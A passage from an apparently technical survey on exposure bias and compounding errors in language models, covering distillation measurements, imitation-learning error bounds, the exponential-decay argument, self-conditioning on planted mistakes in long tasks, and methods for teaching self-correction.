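The choice of distance could account for much of the rest. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence have upper limits, but KL divergence does not, and it becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to a token that the expert might choose. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the expert gives one of them a probability of 0.2. If the model's probability for that token drops from 0.1 to 0.001, total variation doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 while KL divergence rises twentyfold. A few bad prefixes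 could therefore dominate the excess error but barely affect EB-C. There is no single correct distance, because KL divergence matches the training loss while total variation is closer to how often a sampled token would differ.

The two experts also differ in how they relate to the model being tested. He and colleagues trained their 4-layer model on the expert's own text, so any gap between model and expert was a failure to learn. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, and Arora and colleagues appear to have tested it without fine-tuning, since they report its "zero-shot" perplexity on WikiText-103. If so, their measure partly reflects the difference between web text and Wikipedia. A long passage of real Wikipedia text would draw GPT-2 towards the expert's style, while its own text could drift back towards web text, where GPT-2 and the expert disagree more. The excess would then grow with length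 even if GPT-2 handled its own prefixes well by the standards of its training data.

Finally, both measures divide by the error on real text. The 4-layer model's error on real text was large, so a given amount of extra error would produce only a small ratio. Both studies would be easier to interpret if they used the same distance, models of several sizes trained on the expert's text, and outputs of at least 500 tokens. On present evidence, exposure bias was negligible for a small model writing up to 100 tokens and may have been considerable for GPT-2 over several hundred.

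### Excess error in distilled models

Distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher, suits this kind of measurement because the teacher can give a next-token distribution after any prefix. *MiniLLM* (2023) adapted excess accumulated error to distillation by using the teacher as the expert, and *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to written-out reasoning. With the teacher as the expert, the measure shows how far the student departs from the teacher. The student can match the teacher after a strange prefix and still produce a bad continuation, since the teacher may also continue that prefix badly.

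In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured exposure bias in models that answer questions about images. The language models inside the students had 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, and those inside the teachers had 7 or 8 billion. They used 1,000 examples with reference answers of more than 100 tokens. After SFT or ordinary distillation, the excess rose quickly and then levelled off at around 30%. Even these students are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the figure may not apply to the leading models.

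The measure is cumulative, so if it stays level at 30%, each later token has roughly 30% more error than it would have after the teacher's text, and this penalty has stopped growing. This is evidence that self-written prefixes do harm, but the harm appears to compound only near the start of the answer. Chen and colleagues correctly describe the gap in accumulated error as widening, but it would widen even if every token added the same amount to it.

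They then added a training step that takes the student one token away from the reference answer. At each position, the student proposes four tokens and learns to match the teacher's prediction after each one. This kept the excess within 10% of zero and raised the average score on six benchmarks from 65.0 to 66.4. The fall in exposure bias probably explains little of that gain. The score rose by 2.6 points on MMB, a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions normally require very little self-written text. The extra training also gives the student many more of the teacher's predictions to learn from, which could help with answers of any length.

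Distillation can also reduce the excess without training the student on its own text. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTILLLENS*, trained students of 120 million to 1.1 billion parameters on fixed text, matching the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final predictions. They report a markedly lower excess than with standard distillation. A student that imitates its teacher more closely may also stay closer to it on unfamiliar prefixes. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) gives a bound on exposure bias that weights each departure from the teacher by its effect on the rest of the output. The bound suggests that most of the benefit could come from getting a few consequential tokens right, which a student can learn from the teacher's own text.

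## Error bounds: when teacher-forced mistakes must compound and when they need not

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that a learner trained only on an expert's demonstrations can, in the worst case, suffer losses that grow with the square of the task's length. The excess error that Arora and colleagues measured in GPT-2 was far below this worst case. Later theorems rule out such growth under different assumptions, and whether they apply to a language model depends on which of those assumptions it meets.

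### The quadratic bound and the expert's corrections

Let H be the number of steps, and suppose the learner disagrees with the expert with probability e per step on the states that the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+eH^2,$$

where J(π) is the learner's expected total cost and J(π\*) is the expert's. One factor of H counts the opportunities to make a first mistake. The other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil, because the learner has no training on the states it reaches afterwards.

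With e = 0.001 and H = 1,000, a learner that always recovers at once makes about one mistake per run, since eH = 1. But eH² is 1,000, so the bound also allows failure for most of the run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula from Kääriäinen for a case in which the growth really is quadratic. A toy task gives the same formula. The right output is a row of 1,000 A's, and the model has learned to repeat the last letter, except that one time in 1,000 it switches between A and B. On true prefixes, it gets one letter in 1,000 wrong. When it continues its own output, a switch to B lasts until the next switch, and the expected number of wrong letters is

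$$\frac{H}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2e)^{H+1}}{4e}+\frac12,$$

or about 284. For rows of 100 and 200 letters it is 4.7 and 17.7, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's own runs. In each later round, the learner acts on its own, the expert labels every state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there, and the learner retrains on all the examples collected so far. In the toy task, the expert would write A after a B, so the model would learn to switch back to A.

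Suppose the learner now disagrees with the expert at rate e on the states that it visits itself, and that one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The learner's cost then exceeds the expert's by at most ueH. If the expert can recover within a few steps, as when a writer names the wrong capital city and corrects it in the next sentence, u is a small constant and the bound is linear in H. But u may be as large as H for a mistake that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and the bound is then quadratic again. The two bounds also use different error rates, and a low rate may be harder to achieve on the learner's own states than on the expert's.

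DAgger avoids the misaligned targets of scheduled sampling because the expert chooses each label to suit the prefix the learner wrote. A fixed collection of text can't supply such labels because nobody wrote continuations of this model's mistakes, so DAgger needs a person or a stronger model that can respond to any prefix.

Reinforcement learning also trains on the learner's own states, but a reward doesn't supply the right token, as an expert's correction would. The linear bound assumes that the learner already agrees with the expert on its own states, and a policy-gradient update doesn't guarantee that. So the bound doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning.

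A reward carries some information that labels lack. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) points out that methods like DAgger "neither require nor benefit from" information about the cost of each action. Such a method counts a misplaced comma and a wrong final answer as equal disagreements with the expert. The paper extends the approach to use costs as well.

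### The teacher-forced loss as a distance between whole outputs

The quadratic bound might suggest that teacher forcing optimises the wrong quantity, since the loss involves only true prefixes. In fact its average already measures how far the model's own outputs are from the data. If P is the distribution of the data, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[-\log P(y\mid x)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

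The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, so minimising the loss means minimising the KL divergence. And π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y when it generates freely, with each token conditioned on its own earlier ones. The divergence therefore compares the data with complete outputs of the model. It also splits into one term per token:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

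Every prefix in this sum comes from the data, yet the sum equals the divergence between whole outputs. It is zero only if the model's freely generated text has the same distribution as the data. The objective is therefore unbiased, unlike that of scheduled sampling.

Exposure bias can arise only if training doesn't reach that minimum, whether because the data are limited, the model can't represent the true distribution, or the optimiser fails to find it. A small loss per token can also mean a large loss per output. In the toy task, a divergence of 0.001 per letter adds up to 1.0 over 1,000 letters, and the model writes a perfect row 37% of the time.

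### A bound without the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra used this link between token losses and whole outputs to prove a much more favourable bound in 2024. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate it as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D_{\mathrm{H}}^2\big(\hat\pi,\pi^*\big)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

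Here π\* is the source of the training text, Π is the class of models that training can choose from, |Π| is the number of models in it, and π̂ is the one that gives the training text the highest probability. The number of complete training outputs is n, and δ is the chance of an unlucky sample. The left side is the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D_{\mathrm{H}}^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*)=\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{\hat\pi(y)}-\sqrt{\pi^*(y)}\Big)^2,$$

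which is 0 for identical distributions over complete outputs and 2 for distributions with no outputs in common. The horizon H doesn't appear on the right. If a judge scores each complete output from 0 to 1, the model's average score is at most $D_{\mathrm{H}}$ below that of the source.

Take a class of a million models, 10,000 training outputs and δ = 0.01. The bound is 2 × log(10⁸)/10,000, or about 0.0037, and its square root is 0.061. The model therefore loses at most 0.061 points on average, whether the outputs have ten tokens or 10,000. The result rests on these assumptions:

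- The class Π contains π\*, so some available model matches the source exactly.
- The training outputs are independent samples from π\*, and the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in training.
- Training finds the model in Π with the highest likelihood.
- The class is finite, or simple enough for a similar argument, and log |Π| does not itself grow with H. A model with separate parameters for each position would break this condition, but a transformer reuses the same parameters throughout.

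The bound is much less useful for real networks. A model with a million parameters of 16 bits each belongs to a class of 2 to the power of 16 million possible models. Getting the same 0.0037 would take about six billion training outputs, and current language models have far more than a million parameters. The theorem shows that length alone doesn't force errors to compound, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular model avoids compounding errors.

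The new bound also doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who take the error rate e as given, because it limits how large e can be. In the toy task, a squared distance of 0.0037 over rows of 1,000 letters means that the model switches letters fewer than four times in a million. The rate must be lower still for longer rows, because each one contains more examples of the same rule. The units also differ, since Ross and Bagnell allow a loss of up to 1 at every step, and so up to H over a run, whereas the judge's score never exceeds 1. Even if we count every wrong letter, a model with this error rate that never recovered from a mistake would get only about two letters in 1,000 wrong on average.

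### When no available model matches the source

The assumption that Π contains the source is the hardest to defend. Rohatgi and colleagues mention two cases where it can fail: a model of limited capacity trained on all the text on the internet, and a small student trained to copy a powerful teacher. When the class is misspecified in this way, the best model in it may have a squared distance of only ε² from the source, while the model that teacher forcing selects has a squared distance of order ε²H, up to a ceiling. With ε² = 0.001 and H = 1,000 tokens, the selected model could be almost entirely wrong even though a nearly perfect one was available.

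A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose one document in 1,000 is in an unusual style, and training can produce either a specialist or a generalist. The specialist matches ordinary documents exactly but loses 2 units of log probability per token on the unusual ones. The generalist handles the unusual documents well but loses 1 unit in total on each ordinary document, so its average loss is about 1. For documents of 100 tokens, the specialist's average loss is lower, at 0.001 × 100 × 2 = 0.2. At 1,000 tokens it rises to 2, so teacher forcing selects the generalist, even though the specialist would reproduce 99.9% of the documents better.

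In this example, the error grows with length even though neither model predicts worse after its own mistakes. The log loss gives too much weight to rare, badly predicted text, as Huszár complained in 2015, and longer documents increase that weight. Rohatgi and colleagues treat error amplification and exposure bias as the same thing, but error can evidently grow with H because of the choice of loss.

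They also prove that an existing statistical technique, the ρ-estimator, reduces the factor H to a constant. It compares the probabilities that pairs of models assign to whole outputs and caps the influence of any single output. It uses fixed data and never samples from a model, so the data already contain the information needed to avoid the amplification. However, the computation is impractical for large classes of models.

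Methods that fit one position at a time do worse. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a problem on which every such method's error is larger than the best model's by a factor proportional to H. This holds even with unlimited data, and even if the method takes the learner's earlier choices into account, as some interactive methods do. They acknowledge a weakness in the construction. The best model's squared distance is only 2^−H, so the error is negligible even after multiplying by H.

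Rohatgi and colleagues' last result concerns computing time for a simple class of models, in which each token's score is a linear function of fixed features. If a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to something like log H, though √H remains possible. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they give an algorithm that learns blocks of K tokens together and reduces the factor to H/K, but the computation it needs rises steeply with K. The hardness result doesn't apply to a learner that can see the source's next-token probabilities, as a distilled student often can, and they leave open whether interaction could do better. These results therefore don't prove that reinforcement learning would remove the amplification.

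*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives another argument for interaction. It considers learners that can't copy the expert everywhere, such as a robot whose body or sensors differ from a person's. Such a learner must make some mistakes, so it has to interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious. With text, the immediate effect of a token is already known, because the token just joins the prefix. Demonstrations don't show how much each mistake matters to a reader or an answer checker, but a reward can. Reinforcement learning may therefore help a limited model by steering it towards less serious mistakes. That benefit would come from the changed objective, not from practice with self-written prefixes.

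### The claim that accuracy must fall as (1 − e)ⁿ

A simpler argument about length has spread well beyond the theoretical literature. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces its current form to Yann LeCun in 2023. If each token is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, an output of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, however small e is.

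The argument can do without independence. Let e_t be the probability that token t is wrong given that all the earlier ones are right. Then the probability of an output with no mistakes is exactly

$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n).$$

The argument holds only if these rates don't fall quickly towards zero and a single wrong token ruins the output. The second condition is often false, because a model can write something wrong and correct it later.

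The product also doesn't measure exposure bias. Every e_t is the model's error rate after a correct prefix, so the formula leaves out how the model behaves after its first mistake. The toy task shows this, again with 1,000 letters and an error rate of 0.001 after a correct prefix.

| Behaviour after a mistake | Expected wrong letters | Rows with no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate stays at 0.001 | 1 | 37% |
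| Model repeats the last letter | 284 | 37% |
| Model never recovers | 368 | 37% |

Errors cause further errors only in the last two rows. In the first row, errors are independent and just add up, so training on prefixes the model wrote itself would have no such effect to correct. The share of perfect outputs is the same in all three rows, so it can't distinguish them.

When errors cause further errors, using the average error rate for e would make the formula greatly underestimate the share of perfect rows. The model that repeats its last letter gets 28% of letters wrong on average. If those errors were independent, almost no rows would be perfect, but 37% are, because the mistakes cluster in the other rows.

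Arbuzov and colleagues object that tokens differ. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and they argue that the rest become nearly certain as context accumulates. With k such key tokens, they estimate the probability of a correct output as

$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

If key tokens have an error rate of 1% and the others have none, a 1,000-token output with 90 key tokens is right 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9%, a 10,000-token output has 900 of them and is right only 0.01% of the time. Accuracy still decays exponentially with length, but more slowly. For the decay to be slower than exponential, the number of key tokens must grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but they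 say nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark.

They also point to majority voting, which samples several solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer. It raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points, which they consider incompatible with uniformly compounding errors. This evidence is weaker because, if a model is right 37% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer will usually be the most common, however the errors arose.

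In a follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) re-examine the results most often cited as evidence of steep decay. They find that accuracy fell mainly with task features such as the number of facts to combine or the size of the computation, and less with the number of tokens. Their error rates are conditional on the earlier decisions being right, so they no longer need to assume that errors are independent. They concede that reliability stays hard to achieve where the number of difficult decisions grows with the task. On their account, reliability in a long calculation therefore still declines, but with the number of decisions rather than the number of tokens.

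Some measurements show a decline steeper than (1 − e)ⁿ. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks that repeat one operation N times. Without tools, the models replaced each letter of a string with the next in the alphabet, added long integers, or multiplied strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. Accuracy was close to perfect on short problems, then collapsed at characteristic lengths between 7 and 344. A constant, independent error rate did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task.

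Hou and colleagues describe the collapse with the formula

$$\text{accuracy}=\exp\!\big(-\beta_0\,N\,\alpha^{N-1}\big),$$

in which β₀ is a basic error rate and α is the factor by which the rate per step grows with each extra step. With α = 1, it reduces to the ordinary exponential. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.05, accuracy at 50 steps is 58%, compared with 95% at a constant rate, and at 100 steps it is practically zero, compared with 90%. The fitted values of α ran from 1.003 to 1.10. Other curves with two parameters fitted about as well, so the data establish the steepness but not this particular law. The two-rate model with a fixed share of key tokens doesn't predict it either, since that also gives an exponential.

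Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. Their measure doesn't show this, because it counts only perfect answers, and the product formula for those involves only correct prefixes. A longer string may make every position harder, for example if the model loses its place in the input. Errors could still have spread without this being visible in the final answers. Some of the models reasoned before answering, and each reply contained ten problems, so a slip in the reasoning or in one problem might have led to another. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves the mechanism open.

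### Errors that cause further errors

*Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of earlier mistakes by comparing a model's loss at the last step of a task after its own earlier steps with its loss after the correct ones. The difference excludes the difficulty of the last step itself, which raises both losses. The paper bounds this difference using the sensitivity of each step to small changes in the steps before it. In the simplest case, each step depends only on the previous one and multiplies an existing error by some factor. If that factor is 1.5 at every step, an error becomes 7.6 times as large after five steps, while a factor of 0.8 reduces it to about a third.

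Models of one to two billion parameters were fine-tuned to carry out graph algorithms, such as finding shortest paths, on graphs with ten nodes. Over one to six steps, the gap grew faster than linearly. This is direct evidence that earlier errors caused later ones, at least in small models on tasks where each step uses earlier results. The bound rose in a similar way but was about 8 times the real gap for a Qwen model and 100,000 to a million times the real gap for Llama and Gemma models. The bound may indicate which models are less stable, but it can't predict how large their errors will be.

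Li and colleagues also prove that teacher forcing can produce a model that shrinks its errors. They trained small transformers to estimate a function's coefficients step by step by imitating gradient descent. Each step of gradient descent moves the estimate closer to the solution from wherever it currently is, so a model that has learned the rule partly corrects its previous mistake, even though it was trained only on true steps. For linear and quadratic functions, they prove that training reaches such a model and that the final error becomes very small.

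For the graph algorithms and two tasks that require tracking changing values, Li and colleagues reduced the amplification by training on shorter written reasoning and simulating low-precision weights during training. The sensitivity measure fell by a factor of three to eight, and accuracy rose by an average of 3.5% over the alternatives they tested. Neither change trains the model on its own output. Shorter reasoning also has fewer steps where a first mistake can occur, so lower amplification may explain only part of the gain.

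## Long step-by-step tasks: models that err more after seeing their own errors

Li and colleagues found that small models did worse after their own earlier steps, but the tasks ended after six steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) followed models for 100 turns and controlled how many of the earlier answers were wrong. They describe exposure bias as a similar problem at the level of single tokens, and cite Ranzato and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to address it.

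### A running sum with planted mistakes

The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the right answers are 88 and then 57. The model doesn't need outside knowledge or a plan of its own, so any errors come from how it executes the steps.

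Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that many failures. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers, so the difficulty seems to lie in maintaining the total.

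Each turn is scored separately, so an old error carried forward doesn't count as a new one. A model that writes 60 instead of 57, and then correctly adds the next number to 60, gets credit for the later turn. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on. The growing text or the models' earlier mistakes could have caused the decline.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of past errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even with no planted errors, so length alone reduces it somewhat. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

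Larger models stayed more accurate over long tasks. Given an error-free history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were nearly perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy also fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. Only the Qwen3 models in reasoning mode did not show this decline, with about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

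Because the length stays fixed, this is stronger evidence than a rising error rate that errors cause further errors. However, the model may be producing the most likely continuation, as Sinha and colleagues suggest, rather than mishandling an unfamiliar prefix, which is the usual explanation. A record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. If so, the model is predicting well, and a closer fit to the training text wouldn't help, which agrees with the result for larger models. The distribution measure from He and colleagues would therefore show no harm. A reward for correct totals would be a more natural remedy than practice with self-written prefixes, because it changes what the model is trained to produce.

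### Reasoning, reinforcement learning and a hidden history

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for this result. Reinforcement learning, which was part of how Qwen3 learned to reason, may have trained the model to succeed at the task rather than continue its context. That would support using reinforcement learning after teacher-forced training. Alternatively, the model may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes the working it writes out in reasoning mode from the history.

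The models' written reasoning fits the second explanation, since it didn't refer back to earlier answers. Presumably they recalculated the total from the words they had received. If so, they avoided relying on the bad prefix, which is different from learning to recover from it.

Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still did worse as planted errors increased, so written reasoning was not enough by itself. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, though, because Gemma 3 is a different family of models and its reasoning had to stay in the history. When Sinha and colleagues removed it, the models stopped reasoning.

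Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns also helped it keep going for longer, without any new training. The fewer turns it was shown, the better it did. Some of this gain may come from the shorter text rather than from hiding past errors. The method suits this task because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

Two other remedies did little. The first was a prompt to check the previous total at every turn and recalculate if necessary. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their reasoning improved at first, but the checks soon filled their context and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. The second was majority voting at each turn, tested on Gemma 3 12B with about as many tokens as written reasoning would take. It brought only a marginal gain. All the samples continue the same history,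 so voting can't remove an error that the history makes likely in most of them.

Later work casts doubt on reasoning as a general fix. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong answer in the model's earlier turns, up to five times in most tests, and then asked the same question again. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, accuracy fell by an average of 37% across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three did worse, including Gemini, which could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering. In three open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, one planted mistake lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%.

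When the same question returns, the model can copy the planted answer, which it can't usefully do in a running sum, where each turn needs a new total. Copying seems to explain much of the damage. On science questions with four options, a wrong answer chosen at random would match the planted mistake a third of the time. The smallest Gemma 2 model matched it in 45% of its wrong answers after two planted mistakes and 98% after ten. So a model that resists errors in a running sum may still repeat its own earlier answer when it sees the same question again.

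### Failures of memory, calculation and counting

Error rates can also rise because a task gets harder as it goes on. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) separates some of these causes with a ledger of 400 records. At each step, Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, wrote the number of records so far, added two numbers, and either copied a code or reported that the code had appeared before. The model's answers stayed in its history. Serval scored each part separately over 20 runs on each of two machines.

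| Part of the task, first machine | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognising repeated codes | First errors rose from 0.19% of steps before step 200 to 1.1% after it |
| Adding and copying | First errors stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% of steps |
| Counting the records | No errors in 8,000 steps |

In its late recognition errors, the model either missed codes it had last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier or reported new codes as repeats. It made the second kind of error once before step 200 and 39 times after. It missed codes that returned after 5 or 40 steps no more often late in the run than early on. Even in runs with no earlier error of any kind, recognition errors became more frequent after step 200, though there were only five of these late errors on each machine. Memory load therefore probably explains part of the rise independently of self-conditioning.

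In a further test, Serval changed one of the model's counts to ten more than the true number. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and had not corrected it 20 steps later. When the history is correct, adding one to the last answer gives the same result as counting the records, so only an error shows which method the model is using. This compounding differs from that in the running sum. The model added one correctly each time, so under the scoring that Sinha and colleagues use it would have made no new mistakes, even though every new count was wrong. A reminder of the exact count before every message restored the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

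Evidence from less artificial tasks is mixed. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures of AI agents and judged that 20% to 48%, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine models' replies when the conversation history contains their own earlier replies and when it contains the true ones. On average, using the true history did not significantly change ROUGE-L scores. Under one over-specified prompt, however, the replies based on the models' own history drifted from the reference within ten turns and never recovered.

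*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* reports that the fitted failure rate of AI agents falls as a task proceeds. This doesn't rule out self-conditioning, because the hardest tasks tend to end in early failure. The longest runs are therefore disproportionately on easier tasks, and the average failure rate can fall even if each agent is becoming less reliable.

### Recovering without being able to delete

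The usual argument for training a learner on its own behaviour is that it sees its mistakes and learns to recover from them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) objects that this doesn't obviously apply to language models. A driver who drifts out of lane can steer back, but a language model can only append tokens, so an error such as a wrong capital city stays in the prefix. Swamy and colleagues see no clear way for the model to recover unless it somehow gains the ability to backtrack.

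A model can backtrack in a weaker sense, by writing a correction such as "No, the capital is Canberra". Whether this counts as recovery depends on how the output is scored. If a program checks only the final answer, the mistake just adds a few tokens. A metric that compares a headline or translation with a reference penalizes both the wrong word and the correction. The argument from recovery is therefore much stronger for long reasoning than for the short outputs on which MIXER was tested.

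A right final answer doesn't prove that the model corrected its error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often answer correctly after someone plants an error in their working, even when the working remains corrupted. The model may have corrected the error without writing down the correction, or it may have ignored the working.

Writing a correction may not be enough for an agent, because its mistakes change files and databases as well as text. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at 319 points where they had saved a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The new model got 66% of the remaining targets right after a note that identified the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% after a note without content.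 When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the agent saving the correct value, but left the wrong one in place, the share fell from 50% to 44%.

The note and the rewritten history differ in several ways besides honesty, such as where the correct value appears and who seems to have supplied it. Even so, the loss from rewriting limits how far the running-sum result generalizes. Hiding past errors can stop a model from imitating them, but it can also hide that something still needs repair.

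### Teaching corrections and bringing them out

Many models can correct errors that they leave alone in their own output. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 models without reasoning training the same mistake either in the user's message or in their own unfinished answer. The blind spot is the proportion of success lost when the mistake is the model's own:

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy after the error in its own answer}}{\text{accuracy after the same error from the user}}.$$

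The blind spot averaged 64.5%, so a typical model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake would reach it only 28% of the time after its own.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, and ordinary fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections cut it by 76.0%. Evidently the models already had most of the ability, and teacher forcing could bring much of it out. Tsui also found that common SFT datasets contain hardly any words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while text from reasoning models contains many. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) attributes to Ma and colleagues the view that reinforcement learning, not SFT, installs usable self-correction. These results make that view hard to accept as a general rule.

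But planted mistakes are easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the necessary knowledge, which changing the prefix would not supply.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found the same gap when they tried to teach correction by SFT. They inserted wrong steps into worked solutions to multiplication and small Sudoku problems, and followed each one with an admission of the mistake and then the right step. They trained the model to predict the admission and the correction but not the error. They then tested it on planted errors and on errors from a model fine-tuned only on correct solutions.

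On Sudoku, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters recognised 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the model-made ones. For a Gemma 3 model on multiplication, the figures were 83% and 20%. The planted errors were not simply of the wrong kind, since in multiplication more than 95% of the model-made errors also appeared among 10,000 samples from the program that generated the planted ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned to recognise errors in the contexts where it tends to make them.

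This is some of the better evidence for the exposure-bias argument, because it suggests that a model doesn't learn to correct its own mistakes by training on substitutes for them. Wu and colleagues also say that it helps explain the success of on-policy reinforcement learning, but that is an inference, since they compared two kinds of supervised training. SFT on corrections of the model's own errors might have worked as well.

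Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. One version used ordinary questions as prompts, and the other used prompts containing planted mistakes. They also tried planted mistakes with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a policy gradient. They measured accuracy on ToMBench, a test of reasoning about other people's thoughts, after three planted wrong answers.

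| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with planted mistakes | DPO with planted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 10.0% | 29.0% | 69.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 40.0% | 48.5% | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 41.0% | 45.0% | 71.0% | 68.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning also trained each model on its own output, yet it gave little protection against errors in earlier turns. That counts against the first explanation for Qwen3's immunity in the running sum, at least for small models and short training. Training with mistakes in the prompt did help, and DPO achieved much of the same gain. Part of that gain may come from the test design, because the planted answer was always wrong and a model could score higher by ruling it out. The gains also didn't reliably carry over to repeated attempts in which the model had to correct its own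 mistakes.

Reinforcement learning can improve error recovery when the training is designed for it. *ReflectPO* (2026) returns an agent to states from its earlier attempts and generates new attempts from there, with hints based on comparing branches that had different outcomes. It reports better error recovery and the best average score on benchmarks of long tool-use tasks. The hints add information about what went wrong, so the agent learned from more than its own prefixes and a final reward.

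The method also needs a model that already has some ability to build on. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied GRPO to models that reasoned poorly in Korean and gave them mathematics problems together with wrong solutions. The training did not elicit self-correction or improve their reasoning in Korean. A policy gradient acts only on what the model samples, so it should strengthen self-correction mainly in models that already correct themselves occasionally.

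## Online and offline preference tuning from the same data

When a model trains on its own text with a metric or an answer checker as the reward, it usually gains information as well as practice. Preference tuning allows a comparison of offline and online training with the same information. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. In offline tuning, they train the language model directly on these judgements. In online tuning, they train a reward model on the judgements, then have the language model write new answers and train it on the reward model's rankings of them.

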